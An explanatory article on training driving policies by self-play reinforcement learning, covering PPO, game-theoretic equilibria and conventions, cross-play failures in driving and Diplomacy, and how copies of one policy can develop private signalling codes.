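# Self-play reinforcement learning for driving, and why its policies can fail with human drivers

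## How a driving policy is trained by self-play

Self-play reinforcement learning trains a program by having it practise with copies of itself. The method produced programs that outplay every human at chess and Go, and researchers have since applied it to driving. A single neural network drives all the cars in a simulated town. It acts as each car's policy, the function that turns what the car observes into what it does next, so every other driver a car meets runs the same policy. In the pure form of the method, the network trains without any examples of human driving. It gains points for reaching destinations and loses them for crashing. After decades or centuries of simulated practice, it completes nearly every trip without an accident.

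A policy can become very good at driving with copies of itself and still misjudge human drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to put it in a real car. After the policy had driven for 57 simulated years, they staged 63 encounters between two copies of it, one on a main road and one on a side road behind a stop line, timed so that the cars would collide if neither changed speed. None collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, contrary to the traffic rule. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the order of passing changed in only one of the 63 encounters. The copies evidently had some way of settling who went first that hardly depended on the stop line.

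The policy was also inconsistent around pedestrians. It stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenes. When someone was already walking across, it drove over the crosswalk in front of them in 15% of scenes. The Tartu team's training objective included nothing about stop lines or giving way to pedestrians, so it is not very surprising that the policy did not reliably follow those rules. However, the cars interacted well with each other without them, and that needs explaining.

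### What the policy sees, does and earns

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) applies this to driving with a simple setup. Ten times a second, each car receives an observation: its own state, the position of its goal, up to 200 points marking the road within 50 metres, and the relative positions and velocities of other cars within the same distance. It has no memory of earlier observations, and it cannot tell a parked car from one that is about to pull out. It then picks one of 91 actions, each combining one of seven accelerations with one of thirteen steering angles. The car earns 1 point for coming within two metres of its goal and loses 0.75 for hitting another road user or for leaving the road.

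The policy has to maximise its expected discounted return, written in the standard form E[Σ γᵗrₜ] in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) sets γ to 0.99, with ten steps per second. A goal worth 1 point is then worth 0.67 to a car that will reach it in four seconds and 0.45 to a car that will need eight. The discount therefore favours reaching the goal sooner, and nothing in the formula refers to what other drivers expect.

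The policy in these experiments receives a list of objects and road lines as its observation, so it doesn't have to detect them itself. Engineers usually divide a self-driving system into perception (finding the cars and the road in camera, radar and laser data), prediction (guessing where everyone will go), planning (choosing a path) and control (following it). Eugene Vinitsky, a transportation engineer at New York University who worked on several of these projects, explains in Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving* that the self-play policy handles prediction, planning and some control, but not perception. The policy has no separate prediction module, so anything it has learned about other drivers' next moves is in the same weights that choose its own.

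Rowe and colleagues have partly extended self-play to driving from camera images. They first train a teacher network by self-play on object lists. They then train a second network, which receives only simple rendered images, to copy the teacher's driving, and finally adapt the image-reading part to real photographs. The reinforcement learning itself still runs on object lists, because doing it from images would take too much computation.

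### One round of training

Training repeats a short cycle many times. In the Tartu set-up, the simulator takes a 200-by-200-metre square of the city map and places 32 vehicles in it, at least 15 metres apart and ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus. A tenth of them start parked. Each vehicle gets a route of up to eight waypoints, about five seconds' drive apart. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead start each car where a recorded human driver started and set its goal where that driver was nine seconds later. Gigaflow, a simulator that researchers at Apple built, places up to 150 road users and their goals at random on a map.

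At every time step, the simulator builds a separate local observation for each of the 32 cars, runs each observation through the same network, and samples each car's action from the probabilities the network outputs. The cars can't communicate, and no car's observation includes another car's destination. The simulator then moves every car according to a simple model of steering and acceleration, checks for collisions, and records the rewards.

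After a batch of driving, nearly everyone in this field updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, a network that estimates the discounted return to expect from a given observation. PPO compares that estimate with what followed to give each action an advantage, A, which is positive if things went better than estimated and negative if they went worse. If a car brakes for a merging lorry and ends up with more reward than the estimate, PPO makes braking more probable for similar observations.

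The word "proximal" refers to a limit on how far one update may go. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, the value that Cornelisse and colleagues use in their 2026 experiments, a good action that had a probability of 10% gains nothing more in the objective once it passes 12%. The reason for the limit is that the batch records what happened under the old policy, and it becomes a worse guide the further the new policy moves away. The simulator then spawns fresh cars and the cycle starts over.

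All the cars share their weights, so each update changes every driver on the road at once. An ordinary reinforcement learner faces a world with fixed rules. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the other cars can be treated as part of that world when their behaviour is frozen, but not when everyone is learning at the same time. In self-play, the policy adapts to the drivers of the last batch and then meets slightly different ones. PPO seems to cope with this well in practice. Vinitsky told Interconnects that every training run succeeded at Gigaflow's scale, though he was speaking of runs with around a million simulated cars on the road at any moment.

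### From pile-ups to merging

A new network acts at random. In Vinitsky's account, for roughly the first ten hours of a Gigaflow run, cars are scattered all over the road, crash into each other and drive off the edge. The crashes are useful because cars that collide stop where they are and block the road, so the policy learns to steer around obstacles that nobody deliberately placed there.

As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, so the cars face new problems without anyone designing a curriculum. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Gigaflow, shows the stages of learning in a diagnostic scene where an obstruction squeezes several highway lanes into one. After 100 million transitions (a transition is one time step of one car), the cars leave their lanes and crash. After a billion, they go forward and avoid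 each other, but only those on the right get through. Merging appears at around five billion, though cars in the leftmost lane still mostly fail, and at 100 billion every car gets through reliably. The skills may appear in this order because merging only works once the other cars hold a lane steadily enough to leave a predictable gap.

A simpler task needs far less computation. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their 2025 policy for a day on one graphics processor, then tested it on 10,000 street scenes it had not seen before. It reached 99.8% of its goals, with collisions at 0.44% and off-road events at 0.31%. But copies of the policy drove the other cars, and any such score may depend on who the other drivers are. Game theory has terms for describing this dependence.

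### Driving as a game

*CounterPlay* (2026), a method for further training self-play policies, models driving as a partially observed game with many players. The game consists of a set of agents, the possible states of the world, each agent's actions and observations, a rule giving the probability of the next state once everyone has acted, a reward for each agent, and a discount factor. "Partially observed" means that no player sees the whole state. For example, a driver approaching a roundabout sees the speed of the car on the left but has to guess which exit it will take.

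A best response is the policy that gets the most reward when the behaviour of the others is fixed. For a driver joining a highway, the best response is to go if the car behind the gap tends to slow down, and to wait if it tends to close the gap. Kita modelled merging this way, and according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the model explains human merging better than the assumption that drivers accept any gap above a fixed size.

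An equilibrium is a set of policies, each of which is a best response to the others. Take the two cars at the Tartu stop line and suppose, for illustration, that the car that goes first reaches its goal in four seconds and the car that waits needs six. With a goal worth 1 point, a discount factor of 0.99 and a crash costing 1 point, the returns are roughly these (main-road car first, side-road car second):

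| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | −1, −1 | 0.67, 0.55 |
| Main-road car waits | 0.55, 0.67 | 0, 0 |

If the main-road car goes and the side-road car waits, the outcome is an equilibrium because neither car gains by switching alone. The main-road car gets 0.67, and if it waited too, both cars would be at a standstill. The side-road car gets 0.55, and if it went too, they would crash. The reverse, in which the side-road car goes and the main-road car waits, is also an equilibrium, with the two payoffs swapped.

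A convention is a rule that picks one of several equally workable solutions, such as driving on the right or giving priority to the main road. It is useful only if others follow the same one. The rewards cannot determine which convention that will be. Garrido-Merchán argues that in games where all players share one payoff, treating them as a single decision-maker gives the right value for the best joint action, but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions each player will choose on its own. Self-play still has to settle on a convention, and in Tartu it settled on an order of passing that hardly depended on the stop line.

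How much this matters depends on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or a race between two cars for a single prize, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Ordinary driving is a mixed-motive game. Each driver has their own destination and no particular interest in anyone else's, but all of them lose if they fail to coordinate. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, the problem arises because self-play with only a high-level goal does not guarantee that the policy will arrive at human conventions in a mixed-motive game.

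### Test roads and stand-in drivers

The experiments repeatedly use four datasets and simulators. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains about 500,000 nine-second training scenes, plus further scenes for testing, which instrumented vehicles recorded in several US cities. Each scene includes a map and the tracks of the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymax is a fast simulator that replays these scenes and lets a policy take over a car in them. nuPlan is a benchmark for planning software, with scenes from recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. CARLA is a simulator with synthetic towns and realistic graphics. Its benchmark sends a car along routes of one to three kilometres with hand-designed incidents, such as a pedestrian darting into the road.

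None of these has a person at the wheel of the other cars during the test, so researchers need stand-ins. In human replay the tested policy drives one car and every other road user repeats its recorded trajectory, whatever the tested car does. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) offers traffic that does react, if only to what is in front of it. It sets a car's acceleration by the formula

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

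in which v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would like, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* a safety margin, a the maximum acceleration and δ an exponent, usually 4. A car at half its desired speed, with a gap of twice the margin, accelerates at 69% of the maximum. At a gap equal to the margin the bracket turns negative for any moving car, and it brakes. The formula says nothing about steering: IDM cars in nuPlan follow the middle of the lane, those in Waymax the path of the recorded driver. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, describe the result as predictable and cooperative traffic, which makes it a mild examiner.

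Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) tested a pure self-play policy on 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes. Its collision rate was 1.0% when it drove among copies of itself and 2.7% among replayed human drivers. Some of that difference comes from the test, since a replayed car will run into the back of one that has stopped. The rate of at-fault collisions among replayed humans, those that the scoring rules attribute to the tested policy, was 2.1%, still about twice the rate of all collisions among copies.

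## Why equilibrium play is enough in chess but not on the road

A chess program trained only against itself does not get worse when it plays an unfamiliar opponent, but the driving policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained by pure self-play did when recorded humans replaced its copies. A theorem about two-player zero-sum games explains the difference, because one step of its proof fails on the road.

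### What an equilibrium guarantees in chess

Let u(x, y) be player one's average payoff when player one uses policy x and player two uses policy y. In a zero-sum game, player two's average payoff is −u(x, y). A policy may randomise, as a good poker player does. By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has an optimal policy for each player, and these two policies form an equilibrium. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) traces AI researchers' long interest in such games to this theorem. Let (x\*, y\*) be the equilibrium and v be player one's average payoff there, which is called the value of the game.

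Since y\* is a best response to x\*, player two cannot get more than −v against x\*. The game is zero-sum, so x\* guarantees player one at least v. This means u(x\*, y) ≥ v for every policy y, whether player two is a grandmaster, a beginner or a program from another laboratory.

Now suppose that a second training run finds a different equilibrium, (x′, y′), with value v′. Let x\* from the first run play y′ from the second:

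- By the guarantee, x\* gets at least v.
- Since x′ is a best response to y′, no policy gets more than v′ against y′. So v ≤ u(x\*, y′) ≤ v′.
- The same argument for x′ against y\* gives v′ ≤ v.

The two values are therefore equal, and x\* gets v against y′. The pair (x\*, y′) is also an equilibrium, since neither side can improve on v. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. Two programs may have quite different styles, but if both have reached an equilibrium, neither does worse against the other than it would in its own equilibrium.

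In chess, let v be White's score when both sides play perfectly. A policy that plays an equilibrium with both colours gets at least v as White and at least −v as Black, so it at least breaks even over a match with equal numbers of games as each. Vinitsky told Interconnects that a best way of playing Go exists, but that the game is too big for anyone to reach it.

Equilibrium play guarantees only a minimum result. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time, which breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, although paper would win every round. The guarantee also depends on self-play reaching the equilibrium. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it provably does so in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, but it can cycle through strategies in other games. In rock-paper-scissors, training against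 a policy that favours rock produces one that favours paper, then one that favours scissors, and then rock again.

### A crossing with two good rules

The proof depends on the assumption that player one gets anything player two fails to get. This is false in traffic, where a driver who pulls out at the wrong moment harms both cars.

Take two cars that reach an unmarked crossing at the same time, at right angles to each other. Each driver can see whether the other car is coming from the left or the right. The payoffs below are invented, with a much more expensive crash than in the earlier example (car from the right first, car from the left second):

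| | Car from the left goes | Car from the left waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car from the right goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0.9 |
| Car from the right waits | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

"The car from the right goes first" and "the car from the left goes first" are both equilibria, as at the Tartu stop line. A driver who comes from each side equally often averages a reward of 0.95 under either rule, so the reward doesn't favor either one in self-play.

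Suppose self-play settles on "the car from the left goes", while the human drivers in town follow "the car from the right goes". When the policy comes from the left, it and the human both go, and they crash. When it comes from the right, both wait. The policy's average payoff is −5. Both drivers were playing equilibrium strategies, but the two equilibria are not interchangeable. In a zero-sum game such as chess, a human who departed from the policy's equilibrium could not have lowered its average payoff.

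The crossing has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. If the other car goes with probability q, the average reward is 1 − 11q for going and 0.9q for waiting. These are equal at q = 1/11.9, or about 0.084, and if both drivers go with that probability, neither can do better by changing. This equilibrium does not depend on which car is on the left or right, so separate training runs could not produce conflicting versions of it. However, it is a very poor way to drive. Both cars stand still 84% of the time, they crash 0.7% of the time, and each gets an average reward of 0.076. If they kept choosing this way until at least one moved, about one encounter in 23 would end in a crash.

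Even this equilibrium does not guarantee its payoff. Among humans who give way to the right, a randomising policy that comes from the left earns −0.016. A driver who wants a guarantee has to go slightly less often, with probability 0.9/11.9, which earns 0.076 whatever the other car does. In a zero-sum game, the guaranteed payoff equals the equilibrium payoff, but here the guarantee is 0.076 and the equilibrium payoff is 0.95, which a driver can get only by sharing a rule with the other driver.

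Traffic lights provide such a rule from outside. A light signals one car to go and the other to stop, and each does best by obeying as long as the other obeys. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) explains that outside two-player constant-sum games (where the payoffs always add up to the same total), a standard family of self-play algorithms may reach only equilibria of this kind, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player. Copies of a policy don't need a physical light because their common training can coordinate them, but a driver who isn't one of the copies hasn't had that training.

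### Best response to whom?

Vinitsky told Interconnects that once there are several players, the question becomes "reward with respect to whom". Calling a self-play policy "optimal" leaves this question open, and at the crossing it has at least three possible answers.

Self-play looks for a policy that is a best response to copies of itself. The left rule and the right rule both pass this test, each scoring 0.95, but passing shows only that a policy is consistent with itself.

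A best response to a fixed human population is a different target from an equilibrium. If every human gives way to the right, the best response is to do the same. Suppose instead that one human in ten follows the opposite rule. When the policy comes from the right, the other car now goes 10% of the time, which is above the threshold of 8.4%, so going would earn −0.1 and waiting would earn 0.09. The best response is therefore to wait on both sides, which averages 0.45. No human in this town drives like that, and two copies of the policy would wait for each other forever. Copying the humans' mixture of habits, exceptions included, would do worse, averaging −0.12. Vinitsky thinks that if a perfect model of human driving controlled all the other cars, a policy could learn to drive among them very quickly and robustly, but nobody has such a model.

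The best policy for unknown partners depends on the designer's assumptions and goal. If each rule is equally likely, the best choice is again to wait on both sides, for an average of 0.45. If the designer wants the best result in the worst case, the best choice is the near-permanent waiting that guarantees 0.076. The designer can also assume that the partners are themselves trying to be easy to coordinate with. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a formal version of this called zero-shot coordination, in which designers agree on a learning method in advance, train separately without sharing random seeds, and then pair their policies in cross-play.

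*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) explains why self-play is enough in two-player zero-sum games. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and in these games every equilibrium is also a worst-case optimum, so a best response to copies of oneself is good enough against strangers too. In other games with several equilibria, players can count on equilibrium payoffs only with the partners they trained with.

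### How a training run picks its rule

The learning process has to settle on one of the rules that give equal reward, and we can trace how it does so at the crossing. Let a be the probability that the policy goes when coming from the left, and b the probability that it goes when coming from the right. Going beats waiting by 1 − 11.9b for a car from the left and by 1 − 11.9a for a car from the right.

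An untrained policy might go half the time from either side. That causes many crashes, so both probabilities fall. Suppose chance in the first batch leaves a at 0.51 and b at 0.49. Going then earns a car from the left 4.8 less than waiting, and a car from the right 5.1 less. As a result, b falls slightly faster than a, which makes going a little less dangerous for the car from the left. Once b drops below 0.084, the car from the left does better by going than by waiting, and the policy settles on the rule that the car from the left goes. If the first batch had left b higher than a, the run would have ended with the opposite rule.

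In the simplest model of learning, each probability changes in proportion to its advantage. The gap a − b then grows at a rate of 11.9 times its own size, so even a tiny chance difference between a and b grows exponentially. Self-play is therefore unlikely to stay at the randomised equilibrium, where a and b are equal. PPO on a large network is more complicated, but it also raises the probability of actions that have just gone better than expected.

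An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, note that the known convergence results for methods like PPO are local. They show that learning settles near a stable equilibrium, but not which one. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) describes the same dependence on the starting point in a small game with several equilibria. If the initial strategy is close to the border between two basins, chance can determine which one the run enters.

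Besides chance, the rewards can influence which equilibrium the learners reach. Garrido-Merchán discusses the tendency of noisy, independent learners to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, even where another would give everyone a higher reward. The risk-dominant equilibrium is roughly the one that is safer when you are unsure what your partner will do. The two rules at the crossing are mirror images, so neither is safer. But suppose that the vehicle from the left is a loaded lorry, which gets a reward of only 0.5 for waiting. "The lorry goes" is then slightly risk-dominant, and learning would lean that way even in a town where everyone gives way to the right. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) notes that researchers have a limited understanding of how an algorithm's design affects which equilibrium it selects, and proposes a learning rule in which the players'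 exploration governs the outcome.

*Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) describes early driving experiments that involved choices of this sort. The simulated cars had noisy distance sensors and were rewarded for reaching their destinations without crashing. At a crossing with traffic signals, they learned to use the signals to take turns. But they saw each signal only as a number, so before plotting the results the researchers had to inspect each trained policy to work out which number served as green. On a one-way highway, the cars sorted themselves by speed with the fast ones on the right, the reverse of the usual practice in countries that drive on the right. The cars could learn through self-play that traffic flows better with a fast lane, but not which side humans use for it.

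### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The best experimental evidence that self-play can reach an incompatible equilibrium comes from the board game Diplomacy. Players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. Everyone submits orders at the same time, and a player may have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA for this version by self-play, without any human games. On each turn, DORA collects a limited set of promising orders, computes an approximate equilibrium among them, plays it, and uses the equilibrium's value as the target for further learning.

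The researchers first tested DORA on a variant, France against Austria, with the same map and winning condition. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so the theorem applies. They invited top players from webdiplomacy.net and let them play as many practice games against DORA as they liked. In 26 official games, DORA won all 13 as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side, for an average of 87%. Correcting statistically for luck in DORA's own randomised moves reduces the average to 78%, still a decisive win.

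DORA was not close to an equilibrium, though. When Bakhtin and colleagues froze it and trained an opponent to beat it, that opponent won 90.5% of the time. An exact equilibrium policy would have held any opponent to 50% over both sides. The theorem therefore does not strictly explain the victory over humans, but it does explain why training was heading in a useful direction, because in this game a policy that is harder for its copies to exploit is also harder for a human to exploit.

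The full game of Diplomacy has seven players. It is still zero-sum, because the scores add up to a fixed total, but the proof fails with more than two players. If one opponent makes a mistake, the benefit may go to a third player, and the mistake may also hurt player one. Players must also coordinate. An attack often needs support from a neighbour, and the order to support must match the order to attack exactly. If everyone else expects the northern army to attack and the southern one to support it, an agent with the opposite habit will give orders that don't match theirs.

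For the seven-player test, the researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. If both are equally good and compatible, the single agent should score a seventh, or 14.3%. The opponents were other programs. SearchBot was among the strongest earlier agents based on human games. The researchers also built a third agent by starting from networks trained on human games and then improving its play with DORA's basic learning method. The scores of the single agent were:

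| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

The results between SearchBot and the human-start agent are consistent with a difference mainly in skill. Alone among copies of the other, the better agent scored above 14.3% (36.3%) and the weaker one below it (0.5%). A difference in skill doesn't easily explain the results of pairing either agent with DORA. SearchBot and DORA each scored below 14.3% among copies of the other, although DORA's 11.0% was only about two standard errors below. The human-start agent and DORA also did very badly among each other's copies.

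Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA a second time with a different random seed. One copy from the original run scored 7.5% in games with six copies from the new run, and one copy from the new run scored 3.2% in games with six from the original. The two runs had most likely settled on different conventions. Both used the same algorithm and rules, and human habits cannot explain the low scores because neither agent had seen a human game.

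This evidence has two gaps. The seven-player test included programs based on human games but no human players. The algorithm also isn't guaranteed to converge with seven players, so it is not certain that either run reached an equilibrium. Still, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), whose agents stay close to human play, also describes DORA as playing the seven-player game poorly with anyone but itself.

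Self-play can work in games with more than two players, and it produced very strong play in six-player poker. According to *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games*, policies from self-play carry over to new opponents if the game is close to a sum of separate two-player constant-sum games, one for each pair of players. Poker may be close enough to meet this condition. Traffic is not, because even two cars at a crossing can both gain or both lose.

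### Do roads and laws settle the matter?

Driving may have fewer equilibria than Diplomacy, because a driver in a marked lane mostly has to follow it, while a Diplomacy player can choose among several neighbours to ally with. Nathan Lambert, who hosts Interconnects, asked Vinitsky whether roads and vehicles constrain driving so much that human driving is not very special. Vinitsky agreed that this is part of why self-play works for driving, since institutions, laws and norms leave people much less freedom than one might think.

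The best-known arbitrary rule of the road is which side to drive on, and a map that shows traffic directions specifies it. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. In one scene, two oncoming cars both drifted to their right and collided head-on. The researchers then continued training by self-play on maps of Singapore, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. The policy learned to keep left, and the share of trips that reached their goal rose from 42% to over 90%. Sisask and colleagues, whose reward included small terms for following lanes, likewise found that their policy turned from the wrong lane in only one of 128 scenes in Tartu.

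Most of the time, drivers don't need a convention. *Nocturne* (2022), an early benchmark for driving with many learning agents, counted how often the recorded paths of human-driven cars crossed in its short street scenes. About 75% of the vehicles did not cross another vehicle's path. This count leaves out some interactions, such as two oncoming cars that both turn left, but it suggests that a policy can do much of its driving without showing which conventions it has learned.

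If roads allowed only one workable convention, policies from separate training runs should be compatible, and in two experiments they were. *Nocturne* drew half the cars in each scene from one of five training runs and half from another, and found no sign of incompatible conventions. But these policies drove poorly. They collided 20% of the time and did worst where they had to interact, and *Nocturne* warns that arbitrary conventions might appear once agents become more capable. Wang and colleagues' policies were much better. At one stage of training for Singapore, they reached 92.7% of their goals both with partners from their own run and with partners from the other four. However, all five runs had started from imitation of human drivers, and a penalty had kept the policies close to it. Wang and colleagues credit this common starting point for the agreement. Neither experiment paired highly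 skilled policies that had learned without human data, so neither shows that the road alone is enough to make separately trained policies compatible.

A traffic law can narrow the choice only if something in training represents it. Vinitsky said that stopping at a stop sign would not emerge from self-play, because the sign is a human concept. In Tartu, no reward referred to the stop lines, and they had hardly any effect. In CARLA, Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 cases in which the policy had failed to stop at a stop sign. In 62%, there was no other car it needed to deal with. In 24%, it gave way, but before or after the sign, not where people expect a car to stop. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

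A deadlock like the one at the crossing occurred in the same tests. The policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while one of CARLA's own simulated cars was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither made way for the other. The policy got stuck on 17% of the test routes, either in standoffs like this or in tight turns. No law on overtaking specifies who should reverse, and human drivers usually settle it by custom or with a wave.

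Even if law and road layout settle almost every encounter, the few they leave open could matter a great deal. Vinitsky puts human crashes at one every 20,000 to 100,000 miles. Suppose that a car has one encounter per mile in which somebody must give way, that law and layout settle 999 of every 1,000, and that the policy follows the wrong convention in the remaining one. If half of those mismatches end in a crash and half in a standoff, as at the crossing, the car crashes every 2,000 miles, at least ten times as often as a human. Real drivers often brake at the last moment, so the actual rate would be lower.

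## How copies of one policy develop private signals

Copies of a policy can learn to signal to each other, as human drivers do with a wave, but self-play does not favor signals that people understand. In a hypothetical example Vinitsky gave to Interconnects, cars might, after a lot of self-play, flash their blinkers "left, left, right, right, left, left" to announce a left turn at 25 miles per hour. Game theory explains how such a code could arise, and experiments with simpler games have produced codes of the same kind.

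### Twenty-four codes for four intentions

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic problem, now called a Lewis signalling game, in 1969. A sender has one of k equally likely intentions and shows one of k patterns. A receiver sees only the pattern and has to guess the intention. Both get 1 point if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. On the road, the sender might be a car approaching a junction, and the next car guesses by acting as if the first will, say, turn left. The patterns affect the score only through the receiver's guess, and game theorists call such signals cheap talk.

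In a perfect code, each intention has its own pattern and the receiver reads every pattern correctly. With k intentions and k patterns, the first intention can take any of the k patterns, the second any of the remaining k − 1, and so on, so there are k! perfect codes. Four intentions (turn left, turn right, go straight, stop) and four patterns give 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Each code earns 1 point per message, so the reward doesn't determine which one the copies learn.

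Suppose a sender and a receiver each use one of these codes, drawn at random. Whatever pattern the sender shows, the receiver's code is equally likely to link it to any of the four intentions. On average, the receiver therefore reads 1/k of the messages correctly, or 25% for k = 4, which is no better than guessing. Individual pairings vary widely. Of the 24 codes the receiver might have, one agrees with the sender's on all four messages, six agree on two, eight on one, and nine on none, so the receiver misreads every message in more than a third of pairings.

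Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, make the same point about learned codes in general. If you swap the symbols and adapt the receiver to match, the payoff stays the same, but the new sender's code no longer matches the old receiver's. Blinkers allow even more codes than the four-pattern game. Six flashes, each left or right, make 64 patterns, so there are about 15 million ways to assign four intentions to different patterns.

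### From a chance correlation to a code

An untrained network flashes its blinkers at random, so a code has to grow out of noise. The smallest case has two equally likely intentions, left and right, and two patterns, A and B. Let d be how much more often the policy shows A before a left turn than before a right turn, and let e be how much more often it guesses "left" after seeing A than after seeing B. Adding up the possible cases gives an average reward of

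½(1 + d · e).

Suppose that in an early batch d is 0.02 by chance and e is zero. The reward is still ½, because no car reacts to the patterns yet. But a car that took A to mean "left" would be correct 51% of the time, so training raises e. Once e is above zero, other cars react slightly better to a car that shows A before its left turns than to one that shows B, so training raises d. In the simplest model of learning, d and e each grow at a rate proportional to the other, so the chance difference grows exponentially, as it did at the crossing, until the code is perfect. If d had started at −0.02, the same process would have ended with A meaning "right".

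Self-play makes private signals easier to develop because the car that flashes and the car that watches run the same network. Once an update teaches the policy to read A as "left", no driver in the simulation still follows an older code and misreads the new one. In a real town, if a learner began to use A for "left" where everyone else used it for "right", other drivers would misread the signal and the learner would soon notice.

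*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* describes an experiment with almost exactly this game, a tiny version of the card game Hanabi. One player sees a hand of cards and must tell the others which hand it is using only its choice of actions. Two opposite conventions work equally well. In 30 training runs from different random starts, some runs settled on one convention and the rest on the other, and players from runs with opposite conventions miscoordinated when paired.

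### When nobody reads the signals

The game also has an equilibrium in which the patterns mean nothing, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. If receivers ignore the blinkers, it doesn't matter what senders flash, and if senders flash at random, receivers gain nothing by looking. This equilibrium is fragile when both turns are equally likely, because even a tiny correlation between pattern and turn can start to grow.

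The state in which blinkers carry no information is much more stable when one intention is more common than the other. If 80% of cars turn left at a junction, a receiver who ignores the blinkers and always expects a left turn is right 80% of the time. Pattern B should change that expectation only if it is more than four times as likely before a right turn as before a left turn. A chance difference between 51% and 49% is far too small, so receivers learn to ignore the blinkers, and senders never get a reason to make them informative. But if mistaking a right turn for a left one does four times as much harm as the opposite mistake, even a slight correlation is worth acting on again. Private codes should therefore be most likely where cars can't easily guess each other's intentions, or where a wrong guess about a rare manoeuvre causes a crash.

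Conflicting interests can also keep a signal meaningless. In Lewis's game both players get the same reward, whereas two drivers at a crossing both want to avoid a crash but would each rather go first. If some pattern made other cars give way, every car would flash it, and it would no longer carry any information. A signal for "I am turning left" is more likely to keep its meaning, since the sender usually benefits when others know about the turn.

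### Signalling by the way a car moves

Private codes could develop even in a simulator without blinkers, because a signal only needs to be something that one car can vary and another can see. A car can creep forward at a junction to show that it means to go, brake early to offer a gap, or keep to the left of its lane before turning left. People read such cues too, but a cue may mean something different to them than it does between copies of the policy. A human driver might creep half a metre past the line to claim the right to go, or just to get a better view. Copies of a policy could also use much finer differences in movement than people can, because the simulator gives them each other's positions and speeds as numbers.

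In Gigaflow, for example, each agent observes the sizes, locations, orientations and velocities of nearby road users, but not their accelerations or destinations, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe it. The list does not include blinkers, so Vinitsky's blinker code could not have arisen in Gigaflow, the system he was discussing. The network is also feed-forward, so it computes each action from the current observation and lacks the memory needed to read a sequence of six flashes. An agent can still detect from a single observation that a neighbour is slow or off-centre in its lane.

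Bullard and colleagues showed that agents can develop a private code using motion alone. Their senders were simulated robot arms with four joints, which moved to convey one of ten intentions, such as "yes" or "come here". The researchers added noise to the movements so that different messages had to look clearly different. Receivers identified the intentions almost perfectly when paired with the senders they had trained with, but did badly with other senders. The team then trained an outside observer on one group of senders and tested it on senders it had never seen. In the basic version of this test, training on many private codes had not taught the observer to read new ones. It identified 30% of the intentions, less than the 34% it would have got by always naming the most common one.

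However, the effort of moving can make codes less arbitrary. In a simpler experiment, Bullard and colleagues used five intentions, some more common than others, and ten abstract signals. Pairs that had trained together reached 97% accuracy, but agents that had trained separately reached only 15% with each other. When each signal required a known amount of energy, accuracy between separately trained agents rose to 58%, because every sender had a reason to use the lowest-energy signals for the most common intentions. Early braking delays a car, so policies from separate training runs may agree more about its meaning than about that of a blinker pattern. A shift of a few centimetres within the lane takes almost no time or effort, so these policies could easily give it different meanings.

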